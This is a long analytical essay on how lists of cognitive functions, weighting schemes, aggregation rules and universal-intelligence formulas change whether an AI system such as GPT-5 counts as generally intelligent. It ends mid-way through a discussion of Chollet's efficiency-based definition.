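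Suppose someone remembers a shopping list by repeating some of the words to herself and picturing some of the things. We could divide this capacity by stage, into taking the list in, keeping it and recalling it, or by material, into memory for words and memory for images. Both analyses cover the same six smaller jobs, such as keeping words and recalling images, but the first sorts them into three groups of two and the second into two groups of three.

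Both analyses are correct, and they are useful to different people. An anaesthetist may want to know whether a sedative stops patients from taking things in or from recalling them later. A therapist whose patient forgets words but not pictures needs the analysis by material.

A realist could reply that the strengths of the interactions might still favour one analysis. If keeping words interacts strongly with recalling words but hardly with keeping images, then the division by material is closer to how this person's memory works. This is a fair point, so pluralists can't assume that all decompositions describe a mind equally well. But the analysis by stage would still be true and still be the one the anaesthetist needs.

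Even if more than one decomposition is correct, some explain more than others. Cummins thought an analysis explains more if the smaller capacities are simpler than the original and different in kind from it. Dividing the ability to remember ten items into remembering the first five and remembering the last five is accurate but explains very little, because each half is the same kind of capacity as the whole.

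### Catalogues of the mind

Some neuroscientists hope that evidence about the brain will improve the categories. A first step is to write the categories down. The Cognitive Atlas is a collaborative online database of mental concepts, the tasks that supposedly measure them, and relations such as one concept being part of another. Its entry for intelligence defines it as the ability to learn, understand or deal with new situations, and adds the skilled use of reason, the application of knowledge and abstract thought. This is a short component definition, but the entry's fields for relations to other concepts list no parts of intelligence. The entry lists four tasks as measures, including Raven's matrices and, more surprisingly, a personality questionnaire.

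The fields may be empty only because nobody has filled them in. The Atlas records contributors' claims, which makes disagreements easier to find, but settling them requires evidence from elsewhere.

Brain activity might provide that evidence if researchers could use it to tell which function a person is using. Russell Poldrack, one of the neuroscientists behind the Atlas, called this reverse inference and warned in 2006 that it is often weak. Suppose one task in ten is a memory task, and a region is active in 80 percent of memory tasks and 40 percent of other tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, the region will be active in 80 memory tasks and 360 others, so when it is active, the chance that the person is doing a memory task is 18 percent. If the region were active in 5 percent of other tasks, the chance would be 64 percent. The strength of the inference depends on how selective the region is, and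 many regions are not very selective.

Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse holds that evolution and learning tend to put existing circuits to new uses instead of building new ones, so one region may help with movement, language and arithmetic. These abilities would then differ mostly in which regions work together. Viola's *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints* traces the rival idea that each mental function has its own place in the brain back to phrenology. It discusses two alternatives: accepting that functions and regions match many to many, or rethinking what we are trying to match.

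If Anderson is right, neuroscientists can't determine the number of functions by counting brain regions. The functions can still be real, because two abilities that share circuits can achieve different things, and a list of capacities requires only that difference. Neuroscientists might also be able to describe what a region contributes to all its uses, but probably not with an everyday word like "memory".

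### Deriving categories from 18,155 articles

Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021) tried to derive the categories from data in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*. They collected 18,155 articles that report locations of brain activity, usually from brain scans. A program assigned the 605,292 reported locations to 118 brain structures and searched the articles' text for 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks, such as "emotional memory" and "face".

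Beam and colleagues then measured how strongly each term is associated with each structure. Suppose that, out of 10,000 articles, 200 use a certain term and 500 report activity in a certain structure. If the two were unrelated, about 10 articles would do both. If 80 do, the pair occurs eight times as often as expected, and its score is the logarithm of eight. This measure can reveal a strong association even when the term is rare.

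Each structure now had a profile of 1,683 scores, and Beam and colleagues grouped structures with similar profiles using k-means clustering, a standard method. This method requires the user to set the number of groups, so they tried every number from 2 to 50. They gave each group up to 25 terms that were common in articles about its structures, choosing the number of terms for which the terms best predicted activity in the structures and the activity best predicted the terms. A domain is a group of structures together with its terms. They built the domains from 70 percent of the articles, used another 20 percent to make choices such as the number of terms, and saved 10 percent for the final test.

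The version examined most closely has six domains, named memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. None is named for learning, reasoning or abstraction. The memory domain includes emotion, and the cognition domain mixes terms for cognitive control and emotion in a way that any psychologist would have been unlikely to propose.

Beam and colleagues compared these domains with two classifications by experts, the Research Domain Criteria (a framework for psychiatric research that also has six domains) and the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (which classifies mental disorders). In the final test, a program used the brain activity reported in an article to predict whether the article made heavy use of a domain's terms. The program's score is the probability that it ranks an article with heavy use above one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The new domains scored 0.02 to 0.07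 higher than the research framework and 0.03 to 0.11 higher than the diagnostic manual.

This result shows that brain data can improve on expert categories for this purpose, but the advantage is modest and the comparison was somewhat uneven. Beam and colleagues chose the number of terms in their own domains to maximise predictive accuracy, while for the experts' domains they chose the terms closest in meaning to the official wording. Testing on new articles ensures that the new domains don't succeed merely by fitting the old articles, but it doesn't correct for that difference. The advantage was also less certain when the researchers made the predictions with neural networks instead of a simpler method.

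The study also doesn't settle how many domains there are. At every number from 2 to 50, the domains beat chance on all three of its measures: how well terms and brain structures predict each other, how distinct the domains are, and how well each domain represents individual articles. A combined score was highest at 6, 8 and 22. With eight domains, memory and emotion are separate. With 22, encoding and recall have separate domains, as do different kinds of memory. So someone who lists memory as one item and someone who lists storage and retrieval separately could both cite this study. Beam and colleagues say there is no "optimal" set of domains, because the usefulness of a grouping depends on the context.

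Because k-means puts each structure in exactly one group, the method would also give separate domains even if neural reuse were widespread. Beam and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the insula and the anterior cingulate are active in a very wide range of tasks. The resolution of the scans also matters. The six-domain version does not separate pleasant from unpleasant emotion, but recordings in rodents show that neurons in one small structure, the amygdala, respond differently to the two.

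The results also partly reflected existing categories, since some of the 1,683 terms came from the Cognitive Atlas and the research framework. Researchers who already believe in a category also tend to design studies of it and use its name. But the brain data did affect the results. When Beam and colleagues repeated the analysis with terms alone, the domains resembled the experts' categories more closely, with one for emotion and none for reward.

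### Why the brain cannot settle it alone

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that brain data alone could not determine the categories, however much of it there was. They describe three connected problems.

Researchers have to decide which tasks measure the same function. In one test of inhibition, people press a key when they see a face unless they get a stop signal. In another, they press a button on the left when something appears on the right. Psychologists usually say that both tasks require people to suppress a response, but Francken and colleagues think this judgment is mostly intuitive and based partly on how similar the effort feels.

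Knowing whether two tasks use the same brain mechanism would help us decide whether they use the same cognitive function, but the answer depends on how much detail we include when we describe the mechanisms. No two are identical cell for cell, and any two look alike if described vaguely enough. For example, a natural magnet and an electromagnet both attract iron, but for partly different reasons, so we could count them as one kind of thing or two. Similarly, remembering a list of words and remembering a childhood event activate partly different brain regions, which could mean that they are two functions or minor variations of one.

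Researchers also have to decide where a mechanism ends. An electromagnet does not work without a power supply, but is the power supply part of the magnet? In the brain, there is no obvious point at which taking in a memory stops and storing it starts. In AI, researchers have to decide whether a search tool is part of the system that uses it.

Researchers have to rely on the function they wanted to explain, and the tasks they use to measure it, to decide how much detail matters and where to draw the boundary. They had hoped to learn from the brain which functions there are, but they can't do this without already having some idea of the functions.

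Francken and colleagues do not think this circle is vicious, because researchers can replace their first tasks with better ones. The science of temperature developed this way. People first judged heat by touch, and they would not have trusted a thermometer that disagreed completely with what they felt. Later they used thermometers to correct those judgments. For example, a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

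This seems right to me, and it is a better argument against relying on the brain alone than against realism. People might keep revising tasks, functions and mechanisms until they fit together, and then find that only one arrangement works or that several do. Francken and colleagues leave open whether a science may keep more than one stable arrangement, and they point out that researchers could settle on one that works fairly well and never discover a better one. They accept that different needs can justify different categories, as long as the categories fit the facts about what causes what.

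### From several lists to any list

Even if several lists fit the evidence, the evidence still narrows the choice. There are roughly 10⁸⁹ ways to sort 118 brain structures into six groups, so even a billion good ones would be a tiny fraction of the total. Similarly, rotation in factor analysis means that more than one set of factors can fit the same data, but not that every set does.

Evidence can also show that an item doesn't belong on a list. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions. He was actually watching the questioner, who made small, unconscious movements when Hans reached the right answer. There are several ways to describe his abilities, such as good eyesight together with learning, or sensitivity to human posture. But a list that included arithmetic would wrongly predict that Hans could still answer when he couldn't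 see anyone who knew the answer.

If the right list of cognitive functions depends on a purpose, and people can have any purpose, then every list is right for some purpose. But this does not help someone who already has a purpose. A company that wants to make its AI system look good could list whatever the system does well, but that list could be useless to a customer who wants to know whether the system can do an accountant's job.

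## How does the choice of list change what counts as general?

A system can count as general under one list but not another, even when nobody chose the items to favor it. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. each set out to cover human cognition, arrive at ten items, and propose testing machines on tasks that people can do. But a system could have everything on one of their lists and still lack something on the other.

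### Two lists of ten

These are the main differences, apart from learning and memory, which the two frameworks also divide differently:

| Kind of work | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics | Three domains, 30 percent of the score | No faculties of their own |
| Vision and hearing | Two domains, 20 percent | One faculty, perception |
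| Speed | A domain, 10 percent | Outside the ten, but evaluators should measure it |
| Metacognition | No domain | A faculty |
| Social understanding | Theory of mind, 2 percent, under reasoning | A faculty, social cognition |
| Attention | No domain | A faculty |
| Planning | 1 percent, under reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Bodily movement | Excluded, though moving a mouse pointer counts towards speed | Part of generation |

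Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with questions such as whether a shopper who carries a can of crisps to the till is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. A system that answers these questions well earns 2 points out of 100. Burnell and colleagues also include responding appropriately to people in social cognition, so a system that understood the shopper perfectly but insulted her would still have weak social cognition.

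Suppose an AI system matches a well-educated adult in every respect, except that it needs six hours for what a person does in a minute. It has all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, but its slowness would limit it to at most 90 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Suppose a second system is fast and passes every test in the ten domains, but never notices when a method is failing, so it keeps trying the same approach to a hard problem until someone stops it. It would score 100 percent and count as AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, while Burnell and colleagues would find a serious weakness in metacognition. The two frameworks would assess both systems differently, and further testing wouldn't resolve the difference, since nobody disputes what the systems can do.

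Both treatments of speed have some merit. Burnell and colleagues note that a self-driving car has to identify a hazard quickly for the answer to be useful. They also accept that speed is partly cognitive, because a good strategy saves time. But if speed is part of intelligence, moving a program to faster chips makes it more intelligent, which seems odd. Someone studying minds should probably care about that, though someone choosing a system for a job may not.

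The frameworks also differ in which people they compare machines with. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier frameworks, including the ten-domain framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that anyone can use to assess a system by hand, which makes their definition easy to apply but leaves open how many well-educated adults would score 100 percent.

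### One model, several scores

We can isolate the effect of the list by holding a system's performance fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 out of 10 in each domain:

| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
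| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and stronger models have followed, so these scores are useful for showing how the scoring works, but not for judging current AI.

GPT-5's scores add up to 57 percent. But someone could reasonably merge storage and retrieval, since older versions of CHC theory had a single factor for both. GPT-5 would then score 2 out of 10 for long-term memory and 55 out of 90 in total, or 61 percent. Someone could also leave out speed, as Burnell and colleagues do, or merge knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which have no faculties of their own in the other framework. Reynolds proposes keeping all ten domains and weighting them unequally. Only the top row of the next table is published. The other rows are calculated from the same domain scores, with equal weights except in the last row.

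| List or weights | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Storage and retrieval merged | 28% | 61% |
| Speed left out | 27% | 60% |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged | 19% | 47% |
| Illustrative weights from Reynolds | 30% | 64% |

Merging the two memory domains raises GPT-5's score by 4 points. GPT-5 also gets 4 points for transcribing speech perfectly, which GPT-4 couldn't do at all. So a reader who sees a score rise by 4 points needs to know whether the system or the list changed.

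If each domain can be weighted anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, GPT-5's score can range from 43.5 to 70.5 percent. Adding domains can also change the score, but we can't say in which direction without testing the model on them. With metacognition and social cognition added, GPT-5 would score 48 percent if it scored zero on both and 64 percent if it got full marks on both.

GPT-5 beats GPT-4 in every row. It scores at least as high in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But when each system is better at something, the ranking can depend on the weights. A hypothetical rival to GPT-5 might score 6 in knowledge, literacy, mathematics and all three kinds of memory, 7 in reasoning, and 4 in vision, hearing and speed. With ten equal domains, GPT-5 leads with 57 percent to the rival's 55. If we merge knowledge, literacy and mathematics into one domain, the rival leads with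 54 percent to GPT-5's 47. Which system is more general then depends on whether these school subjects count once or three times.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, wanted a single number for machine capability to use in a model of how AI might change human reasoning. They sorted GPT-5's published scores into two components, leaving out vision and hearing. The fluid component covered reasoning, working memory and speed, and GPT-5 scored 14 out of 30 on it. The crystallized component covered knowledge, literacy, mathematics, storage and retrieval, and GPT-5 scored 33 out of 50. Their formula put GPT-5 at 54 percent of a human baseline, although they warn that this is a calibration for their model and not a validated comparison of people with machines.

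They then checked how much their sorting mattered. Including vision and hearing in either component changed the result by less than 3 percentage points, while leaving out the two memory domains raised it from 54 to 72 percent. This makes sense because GPT-5's combined score for vision and hearing is close to its average, whereas its memory score is far below it. The items worth arguing about are those on which a system scores unusually high or low, and these will be different for the next system.

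### What the weights cannot change

Reweighting the domains doesn't change which systems count as AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, because they reserve the term for a score of 100 percent. As long as every weight is positive, that score requires full marks in every domain. Merging domains doesn't change which systems qualify either, if the tests stay the same. Only adding or removing tests, such as those for speed or metacognition, can do that. The argument about weights is therefore about how to measure progress.

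People may call a system general before it reaches 100 percent, though. With a threshold of 90 percent, the weights would begin to affect which systems qualify. A system with no long-term storage would qualify if it were perfect at everything else.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines a claim of this looser kind, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He compares five families of definitions and finds that only definitions in terms of task performance support the claim. He did all the scoring himself, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is an illustration, not an independent test. But he explains well why the claim sounds convincing. "Well-educated adult" suggests a demanding standard that covers all of cognition, but a system can outperform such an adult on "many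 tasks" without meeting that standard. He also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, and who may revise it. These questions can't show that a list is wrong, but they are useful when a company announces that its system has met the company's own definition.

### Weighting by importance

Reynolds objects that weighting all ten abilities equally is not neutral, because it makes a strong claim that they matter equally. He argues that lacking storage is worse than lacking speed, because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, however fast and knowledgeable it is.

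He distinguishes three ways in which an ability can be central. It may be upstream of others, as storage is upstream of knowledge. Damaging it may also damage many others, or improving it may make the whole system more stable. Only experiments on AI systems could measure the last two properly, so for now he proposes provisional weights from human data and theory:

weight = λ × (share of g loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share of structural importance)

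An ability's share of g loadings is how strongly it depends on g in people, relative to the other abilities. Structural importance is a judgment about which abilities others depend on. Reynolds suggests values of λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so that the human data count for more than this judgment. His example weights are 14 percent for reasoning, 13 each for knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for literacy and working memory, 8 each for vision and hearing, 7 each for storage and retrieval, and 6 for speed.

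With these weights GPT-5 scores 64 percent, which is higher than before. That is a strange result for someone who thinks equal weights give systems without memory too high a score. Storage now has 7 percent of the weight instead of 10, so a system that lacks it loses less. An otherwise perfect system would score 93 percent without storage and 94 percent without speed.

The weights don't reflect his argument because they rely heavily on g loadings. Suppose storage had 5 percent of the g loadings and 15 percent of the structural importance. With λ at 0.8, its weight would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 percent. G loadings reflect only how people differ. Nearly everyone can remember what happened yesterday, so the loadings are a poor guide to how much it matters when a machine can't do this at all.

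Reynolds calls the weights illustrative, admits that loadings do not measure causal importance, and wants to revise the weights once researchers have weakened particular abilities in AI systems and measured what else gets worse. He also suggests reporting both the equal-weight score and his own, because a large difference between them is informative. That is good advice, but better weights would not fully solve his problem. In a weighted sum, a missing ability can never lower the score by more than its weight. For a lack of storage to halve the score, storage would need half the weight, and then a system that could store things and do nothing else would score 50 percent.

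### Penalising gaps

The alternative is to change the aggregation rule so that strengths can't make up for a gap. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, does this with a family of means. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The generalized mean is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Lowering p therefore gives weak domains more influence on the overall score. For a system that scores 100 percent in one domain and 25 percent in another, the arithmetic mean is 62.5 percent, the geometric mean 50, the harmonic mean 40 and the minimum 25.

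Fourati calculates the mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results, so that the score doesn't depend on a single exponent. He gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58 percent (one point above the 57 in the table), a geometric mean of 16 percent, and a harmonic mean of 0. Averaged over the whole range, GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent.

The 16 percent needs some explanation, because GPT-5 scored 0 for storage. Multiplying anything by 0 gives 0, so the geometric mean should be 0 too. Fourati avoids this by replacing any score of 0 with a floor of one millionth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other nine scores in the table above multiply to about 0.0073, so the geometric mean is

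(0.0073 × 0.000001)^(1/10) = 0.15

With a floor of one thousandth instead of one millionth, the result would be 0.31, about twice as high, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. The result also depends on the scale. Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, which would give about 10 percent with a floor of one millionth, so his 16 percent must come from scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

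He suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence that a test can detect. By that definition, one millionth is far too low. If evaluators ask twenty questions about storage, a system that would succeed 5 percent of the time fails all twenty in more than a third of cases, and evaluators then can't distinguish it from a system with no storage. A floor of 5 percent would be more realistic, and would put GPT-5's geometric mean at 45 percent. The average over all the exponents is much less sensitive to the floor. On the scores in the table, it is about 22 percent with a true zero, 23 with a floor of one millionth and 28 with a floor of one thousandth.

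This aggregation rule also makes the choice of list matter more. If we merge storage and retrieval into one domain with 2 out of 10, no domain scores 0, and GPT-5's geometric mean jumps from 0 to 54 percent. The same merger changed the arithmetic mean by only 4 points. Splitting domains can lower the score. Fourati shows that if we also take a geometric mean within the reasoning domain, GPT-5's score there falls from 70 to 19 percent, because it failed one small part, the card-sorting test of adaptation. He concludes that even his 24 percent is too generous. But the drop could equally show that the rule gives lower scores when the list is more detailed, since almost any system will score 0 on something if we divide its abilities finely enough.

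Fourati defends the rule by arguing that abilities depend on one another, so a system is limited by its weakest part. He also finds that his scores agree with hard benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to his score of 24 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on a difficult reasoning benchmark, close to his score of 7. This agreement is weak evidence for the rule, because a benchmark score depends on how hard its designers made the questions. With easier puzzles, GPT-5 might have scored 58 percent, matching the arithmetic mean instead.

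The argument from weakest parts is better, but it applies to particular tasks, not to intelligence in general. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics without any long-term storage, so storage was not a bottleneck there. H.M. had an above-average IQ although he could store almost no new facts or events. If storage were one of ten domains and we took their geometric mean, his score would be close to 0. His amnesia was a terrible disability, but it would be strange to say he had almost no general intelligence.

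How much a missing ability should lower a system's score depends on how many tasks need it. Suppose 30 out of 100 tasks in an accountant's job require remembering something from an earlier week. A system with no storage but otherwise perfect abilities would fail those 30 and complete the other 70. An equal-weight average would give it 90 percent and a strict geometric mean would give it 0, but neither score reflects the 70 tasks the firm would get done.

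Fourati says that no single score, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence, and he recommends publishing the arithmetic mean as well. A system with a high average but a low score on his measure must have serious gaps somewhere, at least on the list that the evaluators used.

### Giving half the score to the body

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use a list that differs much more from the two lists of ten. Their framework, LAPITHS, is for judging whether an AI system is a plausible model of human cognition. One part of it is a score for generality, which also starts from CHC theory:

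generality = 0.5 × (average of four cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor ability)

The cognitive domains are quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing and language. A system gets 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for covering it partly and 0 otherwise.

They apply this to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments. Centaur handles three of the four cognitive domains (numbers, reasoning and language) but can't see, so its cognitive average is 0.75. It has no body, so its sensorimotor score is 0 and its generality is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375. If all five domains had equal weight, it would score 0.6, and without the sensorimotor domain it would score 0.75.

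Under this formula, no system without a body can score above 0.5. A machine that could move and feel its way around but could not count, reason, see or speak would score 0.5, the same as a disembodied system that could do all four. Da Pelo and colleagues justify the weight by citing evidence that the body is central to human cognition. Even if it is, that would be a reason to include sensorimotor ability, not to give it as much weight as everything else combined. They call the sensorimotor category ad hoc, and their description of it includes visual processing, which is already one of the cognitive domains.

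The formula leaves out memory and speed because Da Pelo and colleagues expect another part of their framework to capture them. So the weakness at the center of the argument about GPT-5 would not affect its generality under this formula.

This formula is meant to judge whether a system can serve as a model of a human being, so it is reasonable for it to give the body a lot of weight, and it would be unfair to treat it as a rival measure of AGI. It shows how much the purpose can change the list. Three frameworks start from the same theory of human abilities or from closely related research, but bodily movement makes up half the score in one, counts for nothing in another, and is part of a single faculty in the third.

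### Profiles instead of scores

The simplest response to all these problems is to stop adding up the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one option among many, and they recommend reporting a system's profile across the domains as well as its total. Reporting the profile answers most of the criticism from Reynolds and Fourati, because GPT-5's ten separate scores clearly show its 0 for storage.

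Burnell and colleagues, who propose only a profile, call their list a starting point and say they did not set out to give the definitive account of cognition. This modest claim makes their list hard to refute, but it also means we can't use the list alone to decide whether a system is general.

A profile still requires aggregation, because evaluators need one score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues mention combining the results of all the tasks in a simple way or fitting a statistical model that accounts for each item's difficulty. Either way, a strength can hide a weakness within a faculty. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. Dividing reasoning further would reveal these differences, but the profile would then need more than ten scores, and the same problem could arise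 within each of them.

Comparing a system with a sample of people shows how unusual its performance would be for a person, rather than how much it can do. Suppose that people average 95 percent on a speech recognition test, with a standard deviation of 2, and 60 percent on a problem-solving test, with a standard deviation of 20. If human scores follow a bell curve, a system that scores 4 points below average on both tests would do better than about 2 percent of people in speech recognition and 42 percent in problem solving. Its profile would show a severe weakness in speech recognition, even though it gets 91 percent of the words right. That might be useful to know if people expect near-perfect hearing.

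It's also unclear which profile would count as general. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties, and they say it can match at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but the half it beats in memory may not be the half it beats in reasoning. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 (and the scores again followed a bell curve), only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. By symmetry, only one in eleven would be below the median in all ten, and a system just above the median would be sure to beat only these people at everything. If general intelligence required scoring above the median in every faculty, most educated adults wouldn't have it.

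A lower threshold would avoid that result, but someone would have to choose it. They could require a system to match the weakest tenth of people in each faculty, or to have no faculty so weak that it prevents ordinary work. The second option fits Burnell and colleagues' hypothesis about significant weaknesses, but it would require research on which weaknesses cause which failures.

Profiles also rarely show which of two systems is more general. GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in every domain, so we can rank them without weighting the domains. But if two systems' scores were unrelated, one system would score higher in all ten domains only once in 512 comparisons. Related scores would make this more common, but in many cases each system would be better at something, and we would have to decide how much weight to give memory relative to mathematics.

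A buyer doesn't need a general answer to that question, and there may not be one. An accounting firm can work out how many of its tasks depend on memory and weight the scores accordingly. It could also give the system a month of the firm's own work and check how well it does. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system this way before deploying it. They see the cognitive profile as a way to explain the failures and decide what to improve.

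## Can intelligence be defined without a list?

An accounting firm that tests an AI system on the firm's own work doesn't need a list of cognitive functions, because it looks only at results. Several researchers have tried to define intelligence in a similar way, by success across environments, by how efficiently a system learns, or by success at new goals. Anyone who adopts such a definition doesn't have to decide whether memory is one item or three, but may face a similar choice, such as which environments or goals to count.

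### Success in every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence without listing cognitive functions. It condenses many experts' definitions into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right.

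The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a complexity of 10 bits gives a weight of about one thousandth.

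Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, the weights would need some other justification.

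The formula doesn't refer to human abilities, so it applies equally to a dog, a fly or a chess computer. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, IBM's machine that only played chess, to score very low. They don't know how well a person would score, and suggest that some learning algorithms might compare well with people.

### The choice of a reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the rules of chess take one word. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and whose language they use to measure complexity.

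Suppose there are only two environments, a picture puzzle and a number puzzle. Agent A earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and agent B does the reverse. If the puzzles' complexities are 2 and 5 bits respectively, A scores 2⁻² = 0.25 and B scores 2⁻⁵ = 0.03. On a reference machine that swaps the complexities, A scores 0.03 and B scores 0.25, so the ranking reverses even though the agents are the same.

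Legg and Hutter call K "nearly independent" of the machine. Any such machine can simulate any other with a translator program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. A few bits hardly matter when we measure the complexity of a long file, but in the formula for intelligence the complexity is an exponent. The swap in the example required a difference of only three bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a paper on systems that learn to predict sequences, shows that if complexities differ by at most c bits between two machines, the weight of a hypothesis can change by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, which is about a million for ten bits.

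For pure prediction, the choice of reference machine changes the maximum number of errors only by a constant. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicted, so she can correct a bad starting point, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use this difference to show that a bad choice of machine can mislead an agent permanently. They construct a reference machine that gives a high weight to an environment with a trap. The environment behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions), but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. An agent that begins with this belief won't deviate unless the policy yields almost no reward, so it never discovers that the trap isn't there.

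Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter had helped to propose, "entirely subjective". They prove that for any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another. For example, a machine can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

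### Attempts at a repair

Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive objective weights from how easily machines simulate one another. He looked for weights that would stay the same through imagined moves from machine to machine, and found that none exist.

We could instead require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, this "just pushes the choice" to the standard machine. This requirement might not even exclude the bad machines. If the agent abandons the favoured policy only when it expects a reward below 0.001, the machine with the trap needs just ten extra bits to run any ordinary program. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy,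 but it can also be short if that policy is to do nothing, which takes few bits to describe.

In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) study a more promising condition, that a measure should treat rewards and punishments symmetrically. If an agent scores 0.4, an agent that behaves as if every reward were a punishment should score −0.4. An agent that does nothing behaves the same either way, so it must score 0. This condition rules out one absurd result, but it doesn't determine how much picture puzzles should count relative to number puzzles.

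Averaging over all machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this leads back to the same class of weightings, and someone still has to decide how much each machine counts. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Agreement would make scores comparable, but people could also agree on a component list, so universal intelligence has no advantage here.

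It would be better to rely only on conclusions that hold for every reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a theory of how agents learn about one another, acknowledges that it replaced an arbitrary choice of prior beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine, but it then proves a theorem that holds for any machine. Leike and Hutter's results imply that the universal measure can't rank one agent above another on every machine. A short list does allow some rankings that don't depend on weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no weights could reverse their order. Across all computable environments, however, no agent has this kind of advantage over another, because some environment always rewards exactly what the other agent does differently. If two agents earn different rewards in any environment,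 one reference machine will rank the first higher and another will rank the second higher.

Alexander and colleagues also prove that, under weak conditions, any measure based on average performance across environments is equivalent to performance in one particular environment. We can think of that environment as picking a test at random at the start, with the weights as probabilities. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing a single environment in which to test agents.

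Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore developed an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) warns that with computable approximations, initial differences between predictors may never disappear, and that the method of approximation is a further subjective choice.

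So the arbitrary choice is now of a reference machine rather than a list, which makes it harder to discuss. People who disagree about how much weight to give memory can look at how often accountants need it, but they have much less evidence to draw on when they disagree about reference machines.

### Learning efficiently

Legg and Hutter don't mind how an agent earns its rewards. They accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would be intelligent if it performed well enough. The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), because developers can buy any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

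value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

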